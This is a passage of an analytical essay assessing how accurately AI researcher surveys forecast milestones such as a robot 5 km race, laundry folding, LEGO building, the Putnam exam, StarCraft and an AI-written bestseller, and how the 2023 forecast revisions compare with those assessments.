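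If they do, the 2023 date was about 19 years too late, the largest known error among the nine milestones. The 2022 median answer of 2037 would be closer, but still more than a decade too late. Respondents in 2023 brought only the Putnam date forward, but AI seems to have moved from competition problems to research results within a few years.

### The 5 km race

The 5 km race is the easiest physical milestone to test, because the result is a time. A two-legged robot must beat "the fastest human runners" over 5 km of city streets. The best men run 5 km on the road in slightly under 13 minutes, so the robot would need to average more than 6.4 metres per second, or about 23 km an hour, while handling corners and uneven ground.

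The description also doesn't specify whether a person may steer the robot by remote control, whether a team may change its battery, or whether the robot may fall and get up. A judge who cares about athletic ability would allow all three, while one who cares about AI would probably rule out remote control. The survey was about AI, but the phrase "using a bipedal robot body" restricts only the body.

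A robot that averaged more than about 6.4 metres per second over a half-marathon would clearly show that the 5 km milestone is feasible, even though the distance is different. Beating the best human half-marathon runners would not be enough by itself, because people run more slowly over 21 km than over 5 km. A robot that wins a race against other robots may still be far slower than a person.

Levermore and Alexander both counted the race as unmet in early 2023, when the median date from the 2016 survey was still three years away. Respondents in 2022 had put it in 2032, and the combined forecast then moved earlier, to a date between 2030 and 2033. If a robot had passed the test by late 2026, the revised date would still be at least three years too late. If none passes until the late 2030s, respondents would have been wrong to move the date earlier at all. The 2023 verdicts can't be used to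 tell which outcome occurred, because they came before the revision.

### Laundry and LEGO

The laundry-folding milestone needs a more careful test than the race, because the robot has to match a shop worker on both quality and speed. A video of a robot folding a shirt neatly doesn't establish that it is fast enough, especially if the video has been sped up. A fair test would give the robot and several shop workers the same mixed pile, time them, and ask people who don't know who folded what to grade the results.

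If a shop worker folds a garment in 20 seconds and a robot takes a minute to fold it equally neatly, the robot fails the test. The milestone could still be feasible if a leading laboratory could make the robot three times faster within a year, but an outsider would find that hard to judge. A robot could also match the worker on T-shirts but fail on fitted sheets.

The LEGO milestone has no speed requirement, so a slow robot could meet it. The difficulty is that the robot must be able to build any set, and sets range from a few large bricks to thousands of small parts. On a literal reading, a robot that built 99 sets out of 100 would not meet the milestone. The robot must also use non-specialised hardware. As context, the survey described a 2016 system that could join single large pieces.

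The 2016 forecast for laundry was too early. Its 50% date was the start of 2022, and both scorers still counted the task as unmet a year or more later. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 were right to move the date later, at least as far as 2023. Whether they should have moved it to about 2030 depends on tests of speed since then. Both scorings came before the 2016 date for LEGO, late 2024, so they can't show whether that date was too early.

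### Where the 2023 revision fell short

The revisions fell short most clearly on text and code. Python code was feasible before the 2022 survey, and both scorers judged that AI could answer all three kinds of question by early 2023. Respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates for these four tasks but still put each up to five years in the future. The essay date moved slightly later, even though GPT-4 could probably write a good enough essay by then. When Levermore's readers tested the earlier ChatGPT on the survey's example question, about whaling and the industrial revolution, a history teacher gave the essay 5 out of 9. That is a strong pass for a British 16-year-old but not quite the "high grades" the milestone requires. Levermore thought GPT-4 would reach that standard, though he had not studied it closely.

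The forecast for explaining game moves missed by more, if the scorers are right that ChatGPT could do this in 2022. Almost a year later, respondents put the milestone between 2030 and 2033.

The 2023 dates were bound to be too late for all 11 tasks that Alexander counted as met in his first table. The date moved earlier for 7 of these 11 tasks and for 14 of the other 21, about the same proportion. This fits Alexander's suspicion that many respondents did not know what AI could already do, but also the simpler explanation that dates for achieved tasks were often so close that they had little room to move.

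Respondents also revised the Putnam date by too little. AI's 94% score on FrontierMath is indirect evidence, because FrontierMath checks final answers and Putnam judges mark written proofs. But OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that writing out a proof is no longer the obstacle, and the best Putnam entrants are undergraduates. If the milestone was feasible by September 2026, the 2023 survey's date was at least three years too late. This conclusion depends on how the answers are combined, however. The median respondent in 2022 had said 2027, which looks nearly right and needed no revision.

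The revisions for games are harder to judge. Respondents pushed back their forecasts for StarCraft, Angry Birds and both Atari tasks, and both scorers counted all four as unmet in 2023, which seems to support the later dates. But few laboratories were still trying to meet these milestones, and the survey did not include a question about this.

StarCraft is the best example. AlphaStar did not beat the very best players, and it did not work from video of the screen. Levermore first counted the task as met but then changed his mind, partly because AlphaStar won only two of three games against Serral, one of the strongest players, even though Serral was playing under heavy restrictions. A reader objected that DeepMind had limited how quickly AlphaStar could act to keep the games interesting, and that the milestone sets no such limit. A faster version that could also read the screen might well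 have been feasible within a year. If so, moving the forecast later was a mistake, and the 2016 respondents' forecast of 2022 was more accurate.

Forecasts for creative work can't be judged until about 2030, the date AI Impacts gives for an AI-written bestseller. A novel that reached the bestseller list without readers knowing AI wrote it would be strong evidence of quality, but one that got there because of publicity about its AI author would be much weaker evidence. If neither happens, a judge would have to estimate whether a book is "good enough" by comparing it with books that have sold well, and editors disagree about that even when people write the books.

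There is no evidence yet that the 2023 respondents brought any task's date too far forward, and there could hardly be any, because nearly all their dates are still in the future. The bestseller and the race are the tasks to watch for an overcorrection, since their dates moved a long way and neither scorer had counted them as met. A new scoring would help even before 2030. Of the 15 tasks that the median respondent in 2016 had put exactly ten years away, AI had met six by early 2023, and the other nine came due in mid-2026.
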